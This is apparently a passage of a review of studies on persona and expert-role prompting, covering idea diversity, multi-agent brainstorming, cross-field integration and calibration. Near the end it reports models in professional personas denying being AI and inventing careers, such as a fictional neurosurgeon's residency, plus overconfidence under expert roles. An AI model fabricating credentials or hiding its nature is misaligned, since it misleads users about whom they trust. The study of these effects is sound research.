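Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o write 30 plots about adventures on other planets for each of ten personas. Plots by different personas were less similar on average (82.9) than plots by the same persona (87.4). They also ran Doshi and Hauser's plain prompt 30 times, and those plots had an average similarity of 91.0.

Differences between personas can't explain all of that gap, because even a single persona's plots were more varied than the plain ones. The choice of model and the way the plots were generated may also have contributed. The plain plots came from 30 separate runs of the older GPT-4, while each persona's plots came from GPT-4o in one long list, so the model had its earlier plots in context and could avoid repeating them. A fairer baseline would have been ten lists of 30 plots from GPT-4o without a persona.

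The personas also differed in how much they changed the plots. Carlos's plots stood out most, with lines such as "bouncing like lunatics on air-filled streets". Elena, a North American with an entrepreneurial outlook, was the least distinctive. Wan and Kalman suggest that embeddings easily detect comedy, and that Elena's plots may be close to what the model writes without a persona. So some of the measured variety is probably in tone, which is part of the idea in a story but not in a design for a milk frother.

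#### What happened to the stories

In the second part of the experiment, 97 people wrote stories. A third worked alone, a third could request one plot from the pool of 300, and a third could request up to five. The average similarity of a story to the centre of its group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five, so the experiment did not reproduce the convergence that Doshi and Hauser had found.

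With so few stories, Wan and Kalman had only a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. They estimate that a proper test would need about 165 people. The small sample matters most for their suggestion that the plots made stories more varied than unaided ones. An analysis of all pairs of stories supports this for the one-plot group (p = 0.019), but a more cautious analysis, with one value per story, doesn't (p = 0.10 across the three groups).

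The difference from the original experiment is better supported. Offering writers one AI plot raised similarity by 0.87 points in that experiment and lowered it by 0.49 in Wan and Kalman's. The gap between these estimates is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Wan and Kalman had no group that received plots from the plain prompt, so the newer model or different participants could account for some of the change. They also didn't test whether their writers kept the gain in creativity, which was the reason for offering AI plots.

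### Thirty-two personalities

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, asked three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for very short stories, unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key, and slogans for a new smartphone. Each request asked for a single item, which ruled out fixation. They compared the results with 87 stories from an online writing forum, uses from 109 people and slogans from 95 people.

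Their score is a ratio, which simplifies to

ρ = D(model) / D(people)

where D is the average cosine distance between two outputs for the same task. At 1, the model's outputs are as spread out as people's. GPT-5.4's slogans had an average distance of about 0.15 and people's slogans about 0.81, which gives a ρ of about 0.18.

For the persona condition, Azad and Baten set each of the five broad personality traits used in psychology, such as extraversion, to high or low, which makes 2⁵ = 32 profiles. The table shows ρ without a persona and then with the mixture of profiles, at the same temperature.

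| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
| Uses of objects | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Slogans | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.66 → 0.93 |

The profiles increased diversity in eight of the nine cases. The exception was GPT-5.4 on uses of objects, where diversity did not clearly change. All nine values stayed below 1, the level for people, although the difference for Claude's slogans was small enough that it could be chance.

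An extravert doesn't know more about shoes than an introvert, so these gains can't come from specialist knowledge. They fit the view that a role only changes where the search for ideas begins. They also fit the sceptics' view, because the story prompt included an instruction to let the personality influence "tone, voice, imagery, pacing" and the emotional framing. The embeddings covered the full text, so gloomy and cheerful versions of the same plot would have counted as different. Slogans gained the most, and a six-word slogan has little content beyond its wording.

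The effect also varied a lot between models given the same task. When the task was to think of uses for objects, the profiles more than doubled Claude's score but didn't raise GPT-5.4's. Roles that make one model's ideas more diverse may therefore not do the same for another's.

### Other ways to widen a set of ideas

A user who wants variety can also raise the temperature, ask directly for creative answers, or have copies of the model debate.

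Higher temperatures helped in all nine of Azad and Baten's combinations of model and task, but apparently less than personas did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on uses of objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased ρ by 0.14, and adding the personality profiles at 1.0 increased it by another 0.43. Temperature also can't be raised indefinitely, since about one word in seven was gibberish when Dong and Yakura raised GPT-4o mini's temperature to 2.0.

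Asking for creativity can increase diversity much more than personas do, but it can also make ideas less useful. Moon and colleagues tested this by asking for unusual uses for objects. A prompt that explained what makes a use creative scored about 5.2 for diversity, roughly twice as high as their most distant personas. Combining those personas with the creativity prompt raised the diversity score to 6.1, but the combination scored only 3.4 for usefulness, compared with 4.1 for the personas alone. Adding the personas to the creativity prompt had little effect on usefulness, so the creativity prompt seems to have caused most of the loss.

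The same study shows that the ranking of methods depends on the task. When the model had to list ten nouns that were as unrelated as possible, random personas made almost no difference (89.15, against 89.13 for the plain prompt). A prompt asking for creativity lowered the score to 86.05, and a debate among copies using different methods of reasoning raised it to 90.62. A persona may add nothing here because the task already calls for as much variety as possible.

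On a collection of open-ended requests, personas made answers much more varied than debate did. The average similarity between answers was 0.95 with the plain prompt, 0.93 with debate, 0.86 with random personas and 0.80 with the most distant ones. Moon and colleagues also combined the distant personas with debate, which gave a similarity of 0.90, and present this as evidence that the two methods work well together. That is lower than with debate alone, but much higher than with the distant personas alone. Someone who already has a varied set of roles may get more varied answers by keeping the roles separate than by having them discuss their answers.

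When people are involved, the simplest way to keep ideas diverse may be to let them think first. Dong and Yakura had 644 people write metaphors. Some could choose from five suggestions by GPT-4o, and their metaphors were more alike than those of people working alone, much as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Others had to think of their own metaphor and got AI help only with a short explanation of it. Their metaphors were about as varied as those written without AI, although their explanations became more similar in style.

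### Can a model with personas match a group of people?

Dong and Yakura also tried to replace their writers with a model. About half of the 644 writers were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 different native languages. The task was to complete the sentence "It feels like" with a metaphor for each of four experiences, such as their most boring class ever or the most disgusting thing they had ever eaten or drunk.

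The researchers built a persona for each writer from a background questionnaire. One example describes a 31-year-old white man with a graduate degree, an income of $30,000 to $39,999, a position on a social status ladder and a score for political orientation. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, an open model from China, then completed the same task in the role of each persona.

In the main comparison, every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including the people who had used GPT-4o's suggestions. Claude came closest, with 75.3% of the diversity of the people who worked alone. Dong and Yakura then had the personas of some non-native speakers write in their native languages and translate the result. This increased diversity for all three models, most of all for GPT-4o mini. Higher temperatures increased it further, but no simulated group reached the diversity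 of any human group, even at the setting where GPT-4o mini's output broke down.

Dong and Yakura's experiment shows that personas with the same backgrounds as a group of people don't automatically produce the same variety. They describe the shortfall as a structural constraint that better prompting might not remove, but their experiment can't establish that. It has no group of model answers without personas, so it doesn't show whether the personas helped or whether others would have helped more. It also leaves out the revision procedure with which GPT-4o surpassed people in the fitness experiments.

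#### Why other studies found a match

In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o with ordinary personas covered as many combinations of product traits as people did. Much of the apparent conflict with Dong and Yakura's result comes from the difference in measures. Dong and Yakura measured how far each metaphor's embedding was from the average of the others. On a similar measure, the ordinary personas in the fitness experiment reached 73% of the human figure, close to the 75% for Claude's metaphors. The two numbers are this close partly by luck, since the tasks and models differ, but on these similar measures both studies find that personas produce less varied ideas than people.

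It is harder to tell which measure is more accurate. Embeddings probably exaggerate the gap because they also reflect phrasing, while category counts can miss real differences between ideas. Nobody has sorted the simulated metaphors into categories, so by that measure they might look much more like people's.

Azad and Baten's results without personas show how much can depend on this choice. On uses of objects, Claude's ρ was 0.31 with embeddings. It was 0.72 when a language model grouped answers that expressed the same use and the researchers compared how often two answers fell into different groups. A ratio like the second can stay high even when a model repeats itself a great deal, so the higher figure may not mean that wording caused most of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that two people name the same use 5% of the time and different uses 95% of the time. A ρ of 0.72 would then mean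 that two of Claude's answers differ only about 68% of the time. Claude would repeat a use in about 32% of pairs, more than six times as often as people.

The source of the personas probably matters too. A man's age, income and politics do little to steer a model toward one comparison for a boring class over another. The ordinary personas in the fitness experiments, such as an award-winning ink chemist, were shorter but more suggestive. Dong and Yakura needed personas that represented their writers because they were testing whether a model could stand in for them, but someone looking for varied ideas needs personas that differ widely from each other.

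The tasks also differ. Dong and Yakura's writers could each describe a different class or meal they remembered. The personas contained no such memories, so the model had to invent them, and it may well have invented similar ones each time. Thinking of a new fitness product doesn't depend on such memories, and a persona's job or hobby can suggest a product directly.

A study of fiction suggests that richer personas can make AI texts more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), elaborate prompts with an individual author's biography lowered the average similarity among AI texts modelled on prize-nominated fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. Newer models were not notably better than older ones when both received a basic prompt. On average, AI texts varied more within a genre than texts by human authors, which is an error in a simulation of real literature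 but useful to anyone who wants variety. The elaborate prompts may have differed from the basic ones in other ways, so the biographies may not explain the whole drop in similarity.

None of these comparisons tests expert roles against real experts. The people in them were mostly online participants and forum writers with no special knowledge of the task. A chemist, a biologist and an engineer designing a milk frother separately would differ in what they know as well as in how they write, and might produce more varied ideas than three members of the public. A model given ordinary personas could therefore match the variety of the public's ideas and still fall well short of the mixed team that expert roles are supposed to imitate.

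## Does the model combine the fields or only place them side by side?

A set of ideas can be very diverse without integrating any fields. An idea integrates fields only if it needs knowledge from two or more of them to work. For example, a mechanical engineer might suggest a whisk for frothing milk, a chemist a foaming powder, and a psychologist a calming colour scheme. These ideas are very different, but each needs only one field, so together they involve no cross-disciplinary reasoning.

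One way to test whether an idea combines two fields is to remove one field's contribution and see if the idea still works. A milk frother with a steam wand and a voice assistant only places the fields side by side, because it froths milk just as well when the user presses a button instead. A frother that measures how hard the milk resists the whisk, and cuts the heat just before the proteins clump, needs both fields. The electronics would have no signal to respond to without the chemistry, and a person who knew the chemistry but lacked the electronics would turn down the heat too late.

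The test gives a clear answer only if people agree beforehand on what counts as working. Passing it doesn't make an idea good, since a useless gadget can depend on two fields. But the test is stricter than checking whether an idea names both fields, as are some researchers' criteria. The grading instructions in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) favour ideas that join concepts from both fields into one well-formed answer to the research problem. *IDRBench* (2025), a test of how well language models handle interdisciplinary research, uses random pairs of papers from two disciplines as examples of bad ideas, because very few possible pairs would lead to a good one.

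### Five professions and one milk frother

Feng and colleagues tested whether a role makes a model draw on the matching field. They built a reference list for each of their five professions by choosing 45 undergraduate courses and taking topics, 4,469 in all, from the table of contents of a standard textbook for each course. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B produce designs for all seven problems, and used embeddings to compare each design's professional terms with the topics.

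With all three models, the designs closest to a field's topics came from the matching role. A biologist role does bring in biology, at least as vocabulary. But the prompts asked for such concepts, so some match was almost guaranteed, and the match doesn't show that the biology helps to froth the milk.

Feng and colleagues compared ways of arranging the roles by collecting 25 designs from each arrangement and scoring the diversity of the resulting 125 terms. Five separate prompts, one for each profession, gave more diverse terms than a request without a role. A single prompt that named all five professions gave the least diverse terms of the three arrangements with roles. The best chain, in which each profession revised the previous one's designs, only matched the separate prompts. This pattern held for all three models.

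Fixation could explain part of the separate prompts' lead, since they asked for five designs at a time, whereas the single prompt for all five professions asked for 25. The request without a role apparently asked for 25 too. The comparison also favours the chain, because Feng and colleagues tried five orders of the professions and picked the most diverse one afterwards. Those orders were all rotations of the same cycle, so the biologist always followed the computer scientist unless the biologist went first. Feng and colleagues therefore didn't test, for example, a psychologist directly revising a mechanical engineer's designs.

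The chain is the arrangement that should produce integration, since each new role has instructions to "integrate or complete" the existing designs. Feng and colleagues followed GPT-4o through the chain for what seems to be a single design problem. At every step, the model's terms were closest to the current profession's topics and not especially close to those of the earlier professions. They conclude that the model mostly used the current role's knowledge alone instead of adding it to the existing designs.

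The measure could miss some integration. It averages the similarity between all of a design's terms and all of a field's topics, and each design has only five terms, so one remaining element from computer science would barely change the result. But the names of the designs suggest the same conclusion as the measure.

In the frother example, the computer scientist's "AI-Assisted Frother" became the biologist's "Bio-Inspired Frother" and then the psychologist's "Cognitive AI Frother". The mechanical engineer changed that to an "Adaptive Gear-Controlled Cognitive AI Frother", and the chemical engineer to a "Nano-Emulsion AI Enhanced Frother". The psychologist dropped the reference to biology, and the chemical engineer dropped the references to gears and psychology, so the final name reflects only two of the five professions.

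A name is only a rough guide to a design, but this one does badly on the removal test. A machine that breaks fat into extremely fine droplets could presumably run from a switch, without the AI. If the nano-emulsion is removed instead, the design is an AI frother again, which is where the chain began. GPT-4o had in effect already applied the test to the other three fields, since it dropped them and still had a frother. The result would change if the chemistry depended on the AI, for example if the AI adjusted the droplet size to each carton of milk while the machine was running.

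The failure may be due as much to the task as to the model. Frothing milk doesn't require five fields, and the word "complete" allows a role to replace what came before. Each step also passes on only the latest designs, so the chemical engineer's prompt doesn't mention that a biologist was involved. A fairer test would tell each role to keep a particular feature from an earlier one and add something that depends on it.

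### A doctor and a virtual reality engineer

Letting two roles talk to each other should make it easier for them to combine what they know. Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, tried this at Meta with pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agents brainstormed ways new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. In one mode, they worked apart and saw only their own ideas. In another, they worked together and saw all the ideas. In the third, each agent came up with five ideas alone and then ten more in a joint discussion. Every mode was meant to produce 15 ideas per agent.

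To see whether the two agents' ideas stayed separate, Straub and colleagues sorted the ideas into clusters with an algorithm and calculated the clusters' purity, the share of ideas that come from the agent with more ideas in that cluster. Purity is 1 if no cluster contains ideas from both agents, and it can't fall below 0.5 if the agents contribute equal numbers of ideas.

| Pair | Apart | Together | Apart, then together |
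|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and nurse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and VR engineer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dentist and iOS engineer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Roles from distant fields kept the agents' ideas clearly distinct, while the doctor and the nurse were about as hard to tell apart as two generalists. This supports using distant roles for diversity. The score doesn't measure integration, because it would be low both for two experts who had merged their knowledge and for two generalists who thought alike from the start.

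Straub and colleagues interpret the lower scores in the joint modes as a sign that the experts were integrating their knowledge. But with about 30 ideas per session, the doctor and the engineer's drop from 0.74 to 0.70 is a difference of about one idea. The doctor and the nurse's score rose by more than that when they worked together. Only the dentist and the iOS engineer's score dropped sizeably, and that result comes from one pair answering one question.

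The table of themes also has 25 entries for the engineer and 12 for the doctor in the third mode, although each should have had 15 ideas. Some ideas may have been counted under several themes. But if the engineer had more ideas, a random mixture would already score about 0.68, close to the reported 0.71.

The generalists spread their ideas over more themes, but most of the gap in Straub and colleagues' scores disappears after adjusting for the number of themes on each list. The scores measure entropy, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly over more themes. They averaged about 2.9 for the generalists and 2.5 for the doctor and the engineer. The generalists' ideas were sorted into ten themes and the experts' into eight, and a longer list allows a higher score. As a share of the maximum for each list, the averages are about 88% and 83%. The lists also contain different themes. "Haptics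 & Tactile Feedback" is a theme only for the experts, and "Gamified & Mobile Learning Tools" only for the generalists.

When the two worked apart, the doctor still had three entries under simulation and VR training and one under haptics, the technology of touch. The question already combined medicine with technology, so either agent could answer it with an idea that needed both. In one note, the engineer proposes gloves that let trainees feel realistic tissue resistance during simulated surgery. This idea probably passes the removal test, since it needs both the gloves and knowledge of how tissue behaves under a scalpel, but it doesn't obviously require a conversation with a doctor.

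Straub and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the ideas for novelty and depth, acting in turn as a generalist, a user experience researcher, a doctor and a VR engineer. The doctor and engineer pair scored higher than the generalists, and scored highest when the agents worked separately first and then together. However, the grading instructions said "distinct or cross-domain" ideas deserved 6 to 8 out of 10 for novelty, so they rewarded what the pair was chosen to produce. Two of the graders also had the same professions as the agents in the pair. No human graded the ideas, and neither score measures whether an idea depends on both fields.

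### Research teams that keep proposing the same thing

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured both diversity and integration on a much larger scale in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Teams of agents, mostly three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed 20 topics in AI research. After four rounds, one agent wrote a single proposal. Each kind of team held 50 sessions per topic, for a planned total of 1,000 proposals per kind.

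They measured diversity with the Vendi Score,

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. The score estimates how many completely different ideas a set is worth. Two identical ideas count as 1 and two unrelated ones as 2, while two with a similarity of 0.50 count as about 1.75. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets, and their majority judgment agreed with the score 87% of the time.

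DeepSeek-V3 also rated 60 proposals from each kind of team on a scale of 1 to 10 for integration (how well a proposal connects different concepts, methods or sources of data) and workability (how feasible it is).

| Team | Vendi Score | Integration | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 8.52 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
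| Senior, mid-career and first-year researchers | 6.08 | 9.03 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 8.90 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| AI, biology and medical researchers | 4.65 | 9.10 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The interdisciplinary team scored highest for integration and overall quality, but its proposals were the least diverse. The prompts explain at least part of this apparent trade-off. They instructed the agent writing the interdisciplinary proposal to fuse principles from biology and medicine rather than just juxtapose the fields, and they instructed the student agents to write proposals that reflected their limited knowledge. The ratings therefore partly measure how well DeepSeek-V3 followed instructions. The interdisciplinary team also led the team without distinct roles by only 0.20 points in integration, and the judge rated nearly everything about 9.

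The low diversity is probably also due to the interdisciplinary team having the same three fields in every session, whether the topic was robotics or learning theory. Three fixed fields can be linked in only a limited number of obvious ways, and the model seems to have kept reusing the same ones. The team's 924 titles contained only 729 different words, with "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" among the most common, while the students' 632 titles contained 958. On neuroscience, the team kept proposing multi-scale models of how connections between neurons change, often with a clinical use, while the students' titles ranged from memory replay to alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks.

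#### Seniority and deference

Chen and colleagues put more weight on authority. In teams with a leader, the leader assigned a direction to each collaborator, and the collaborators rarely left it. A collaborator opened with a deferential phrase such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61% of these sessions, and with pushback in fewer than 1%. Collaborators' contributions averaged a similarity of 0.63 to the leader's first message, while students' contributions averaged 0.44 to the first student's message. In one session on neuroscience, the leader assigned brain imaging to one collaborator and its limits and ethics to the other, and the final title largely recombined the leader's own themes.

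The team with a leader has the second-highest Vendi Score in the table, which seems to contradict this, but that score pools all 20 topics, so it also counts differences between a proposal on robotics and one on fairness. Diversity within a single topic matters more to someone with one problem to solve. There, the average was 2.29 with a leader, 2.20 for the interdisciplinary team and 2.76 for the students. For the team without distinct roles, one comparison implies an average of 1.66 and another gives 3.09. That team could therefore be either the least or the most diverse, so the study doesn't show whether adding fields narrows the proposals on a given topic.

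Seniority alone doesn't appear to narrow ideas. When Chen and colleagues let agents talk as equals, senior researchers produced slightly more diverse proposals than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). It made no clear difference whether the prompts gave firm or open-ended instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows ideas only in combination with hierarchy. That fits the team with a leader, but the interdisciplinary team had no leader, so its unchanging set of fields is probably a better explanation for its narrowness.

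Using different models in one team may help. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one member, the interdisciplinary score within topics rose from 2.20 to 2.94. But the comparison is rough, because the mixed team worked on only five of the 20 topics and the description of its roles mentions senior researchers but not the three fields. Adding more copies of one model had a much smaller effect, with the average rising from 3.09 for three agents to 3.32 for seven.

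### A debate about batteries

None of these experiments separates the effect of the roles from the effect of the discussion. *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Its system collects the abstracts of up to 500 papers on a problem in battery research and derives two expert roles from them, one focused on materials and the other on manufacturing. Agents in these roles criticise each other's proposals and revise their own over three rounds, and a moderator combines the results into one plan.

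One problem was to design a material for the negative electrode of a sodium battery. Such materials swell when they absorb sodium, so they need empty space inside, but many methods of creating that space are too slow or expensive for a factory. The materials expert proposed growing the active compound on sheets of graphene, a form of carbon. The manufacturing expert objected that this would be hard to scale up and recommended spray drying, which turns a liquid into powder in one step. The final plan was to make porous, graphene-reinforced spheres by spray drying.

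This plan does well on the removal test. Without the materials knowledge, a factory could make the powder cheaply, but the particles might conduct poorly or break as they swell. Without the manufacturing knowledge, the material might work in a laboratory but never reach production. When the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered without papers, roles or debate, it proposed a hollow particle inside a carbon shell. That design dealt with the swelling but did much less to address packing and production.

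Oh and colleagues then ran five versions of the system on 30 battery problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the anonymised answers for novelty, originality of mechanism, handling of trade-offs and integration, giving up to five points for each. The integration scale is similar to the removal test. An answer gets 2 points if it presents several perspectives in parallel, and 5 if it clearly depends on combining perspectives that would probably not have led to it on their own. The table shows the average total out of 20 for the four versions that read the papers.

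| | No debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| No expert roles | 6.90 | 12.67 |
| Expert roles | 9.00 | 13.27 |

The version with no papers, roles or debate scored 8.93, so adding the papers alone made the answers worse. This may be because the model wrote something more like a literature review than a proposal.

Debate raised scores more than expert roles did, adding 5.77 points without roles and 4.27 with them. The roles added 2.10 points to a single answer but only 0.60 to a debate, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. The full system's largest advantage was in integration, the quality that matters here, but most of that advantage seems to come from having two agents debate, whether or not they have expert roles.

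The debaters without roles were the same model with the same instructions, but they had different knowledge because each read a separate collection of papers. Partitioning knowledge this way may be a better substitute for a team of specialists than assigning job titles. The study never had both debaters read the same papers, so it can't show how much the split contributed.

The scores also need some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and judged the answers. The moderator had to use evidence from both sides, which practically guaranteed a few points for integration. The debates used far more computation than a single answer, and no version let one agent revise its work alone for three rounds. Gemini's training data may have included the published solutions, since the cut-off date applied only to the papers the system retrieved. Both experts worked on batteries, and their specialities, materials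 and manufacturing, are much closer to each other than biology and psychology are.

Unlike the milk frother, the battery problems can't be solved from one field alone, because the problem statement required both a particle that survives swelling and a process that suits a factory. The Virtual Lab's nanobody project also needed biology and computation from the start. When a problem requires more than one field, a model may integrate them without any roles. Otherwise, nothing in the problem requires one role's answer to keep what another role contributed.

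### Keeping roles apart and bringing them together

Keeping the roles in separate sessions is better for getting many different ideas. To combine the fields, the agents have to share their ideas, because an agent can't build on a contribution it hasn't seen. But every exchange also gives them a chance to agree on something familiar.

One compromise is for agents to work apart first and together later. Straub and colleagues got their best grades this way, but Chen and colleagues had mixed results. With GPT-5.1 and the interdisciplinary team, having each agent write its first contribution without seeing the others' raised the score within topics from 1.66 to 2.53, but letting agents see everything from the start raised it to 2.82. DeepSeek-V3 also did better with full visibility when its agents were senior researchers (3.13 against 2.67), possibly because each session still ended in one merged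 proposal. If three agents start with their most obvious ideas and then blend them, every session may arrive at a similar blend.

So the number of different role combinations may matter more than when the roles are combined. Five professions in one discussion make a single combination, but they could also be split into 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, each with its own session. The interdisciplinary team in Chen's study produced a narrow range of ideas at least partly because it combined the same three fields a thousand times. Ten different pairs might produce ideas that each integrate two fields and are still diverse as a set, but none of these studies tried this.

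If good combinations are as rare as *IDRBench* assumes, most of the pairs would probably produce nothing useful, and someone would have to discard the failures. The removal test helps with that, and a user can also build it into the prompt. For example, the user could ask a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer for a frother that foams oat milk cold and rinses clean in ten seconds, instead of asking the chemical engineer to "integrate or complete" the mechanical engineer's frother. The first requirement depends mainly on chemistry and the second on mechanics, so a design that leaves out either field will visibly fail.

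## Do expert roles make answers sound more expert than they are?

Someone who knows no chemistry can't easily tell a chemist's idea for a milk frother from an ordinary idea described in a chemist's vocabulary. An expert role could mislead that person in three ways. The model may sound more confident than its accuracy justifies, it may use specialist terms with little specialist thinking behind them, and people may trust the answer more because it sounds like an expert's. Some evidence supports each concern, though it is mostly indirect. The clearest finding is that language models grading other models' answers tend to prefer confident wording and answers labelled as an expert's.

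### Confidence without extra accuracy

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. The models answered sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology while playing an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten questions such a person would get right. The estimates were too high for experts and too low for laymen, because the models' accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

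Xu and colleagues conclude that expert roles inflate a model's confidence, but their prompts test something slightly different. The answering prompt began "You are a", followed by the role. The estimating prompt described a third person, A, and asked how many questions A could answer. It's reasonable to expect a physicist to beat a layman at physics, so this prediction is wrong only as an estimate of how the model itself will do in the physicist role. A model that makes this mistake might also give 95% confidence when answering as a physicist, but the experiment didn't test this.

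The same study did collect first-person confidence estimates when the roles specified gender, race and age. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates in the role of a woman than of a man, and lower estimates in the role of someone under 25 or over 55 than of someone between those ages, while their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. So a role alone could change some 2024 models' stated confidence, although these roles mostly lowered it and were unrelated to expertise.

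Researchers usually measure such mismatches with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, and for each group m they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in the group and n is the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions about milk. In any role, it gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right.

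| Role | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 65% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Food chemist | 95% | 85% | 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30 |
| Layperson | 45% | 25% | 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.25 |

The food chemist role doubles the error without changing any answers. The layperson role also raises it, because the formula counts mismatches in either direction. But the error from the chemist role is probably more dangerous, since a user who relies on the 85% figure will be misled on 60% of the hard questions.

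#### An earlier test that found no effect

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that a role made almost no difference to confidence. They put either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before a prompt that asked the June 2023 version of ChatGPT to reason step by step, answer, and state its confidence. The calibration error was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one.

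The two results are compatible because the study designs differ so much. Xiong and colleagues varied the model's attitude, while Xu and colleagues varied its level of expertise. ChatGPT also rated an answer it had just written, whereas the later models estimated a person's score without seeing any answers. And the models Xiong and colleagues tested usually gave confidence ratings between 80% and 100%, whatever the question, so a confident role could raise them only slightly. Neither study covers the ordinary case, in which a current model answers in the role of a chemist and then rates its own confidence.

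#### Asking about confidence separately

Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy: asking for the confidence estimate in a separate prompt, without an answer. When GPT-4o answered 100 short factual questions and estimated its confidence in the same prompt, its average confidence was 87% and it got 31% right. With separate prompts, its average confidence was 25% and it got 36% right. The paper reports a calibration error of 0.06 for the separate prompts, which must be a mistake, because the error can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy. Even with an error of at least 0.11, the improvement is very large.

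The method can overcorrect on easy questions. In college biology, Claude 3 Sonnet got nearly 90% right either way, but separating the prompts raised its calibration error from 0.04 to 0.17. A single estimate for ten questions also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues compared the methods without expert roles, so the benefit for a model in the role of a chemist is untested, though likely.

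Xiong and colleagues reported good results from an older remedy, asking for several guesses with a probability for each. On professional law questions, this cut GPT-3.5's calibration error from 0.44 to 0.17, though its accuracy fell by about three points. But when Xu and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o on their hardest physics questions, the calibration error stayed at about 0.44.

### What lies beneath the vocabulary

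An answer can also mislead without stating any confidence, if it uses terms that suggest knowledge it doesn't apply. The ratings by Xiao and colleagues already suggested this, since detailed expert roles raised GPT-4o mini's scores for depth but not for accuracy. Medicine offers a more practical test, because a role can affect whether a decision about a patient is right.

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical language models the role of an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points for 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by around 10 points for 201 routine cases.

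Better medical reasoning should have helped with both groups. But the roles also made the models recommend emergency care more often. A model that sent everyone to hospital would do well on suspected strokes but badly on minor complaints, so at least part of the gain may come from a bias toward treating patients as seriously ill. That bias is sensible in an emergency department, but elsewhere it can lead to unnecessary hospital visits. A food chemist role might similarly bias a model toward attributing every weak foam to the proteins, even when the whisk is just too slow.

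The roles changed calibration in the same way, improving it in emergency cases and worsening it in routine ones. So the effect on confidence may depend on whether the role suits the case, rather than on how expert the role sounds.

As in 2023, adding adjectives to the role had unreliable effects. Abdullahi and colleagues tested "bold" and "cautious" versions of the physician role. One would expect a cautious doctor to send more patients to hospital, but the cautious version recommended emergency care slightly more often with HuatuoGPT-72B (72% against 69%) and slightly less often with MedGemma-27B (85% against 87%).

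#### Invented careers

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, documented a more obvious kind of false expertise by asking sixteen open models four questions about the source and limits of their knowledge. Without a professional role, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. When given a role, they did so in 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. In one conversation, a model in the neurosurgeon role described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

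The prompt described a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, so the model was partly following instructions when it made up a career. Diep didn't test whether the medical content was wrong. Still, the invented career gives the reader a false reason to believe the rest of the answer. The model also admitted some uncertainty, which could make the surgeon sound even more credible.

Diep used the neurosurgeon role to test remedies for this problem. Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate at which models acknowledged being an AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the successful sentence varied widely between models, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 90. Larger models were not reliably more open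 about being an AI, so choosing one does not remove the need to check.

Wording such as "using the knowledge base of a neurosurgeon" might avoid the problem altogether because it doesn't give the model a career to describe, but Diep didn't test it.

#### Evidence on mixed fields

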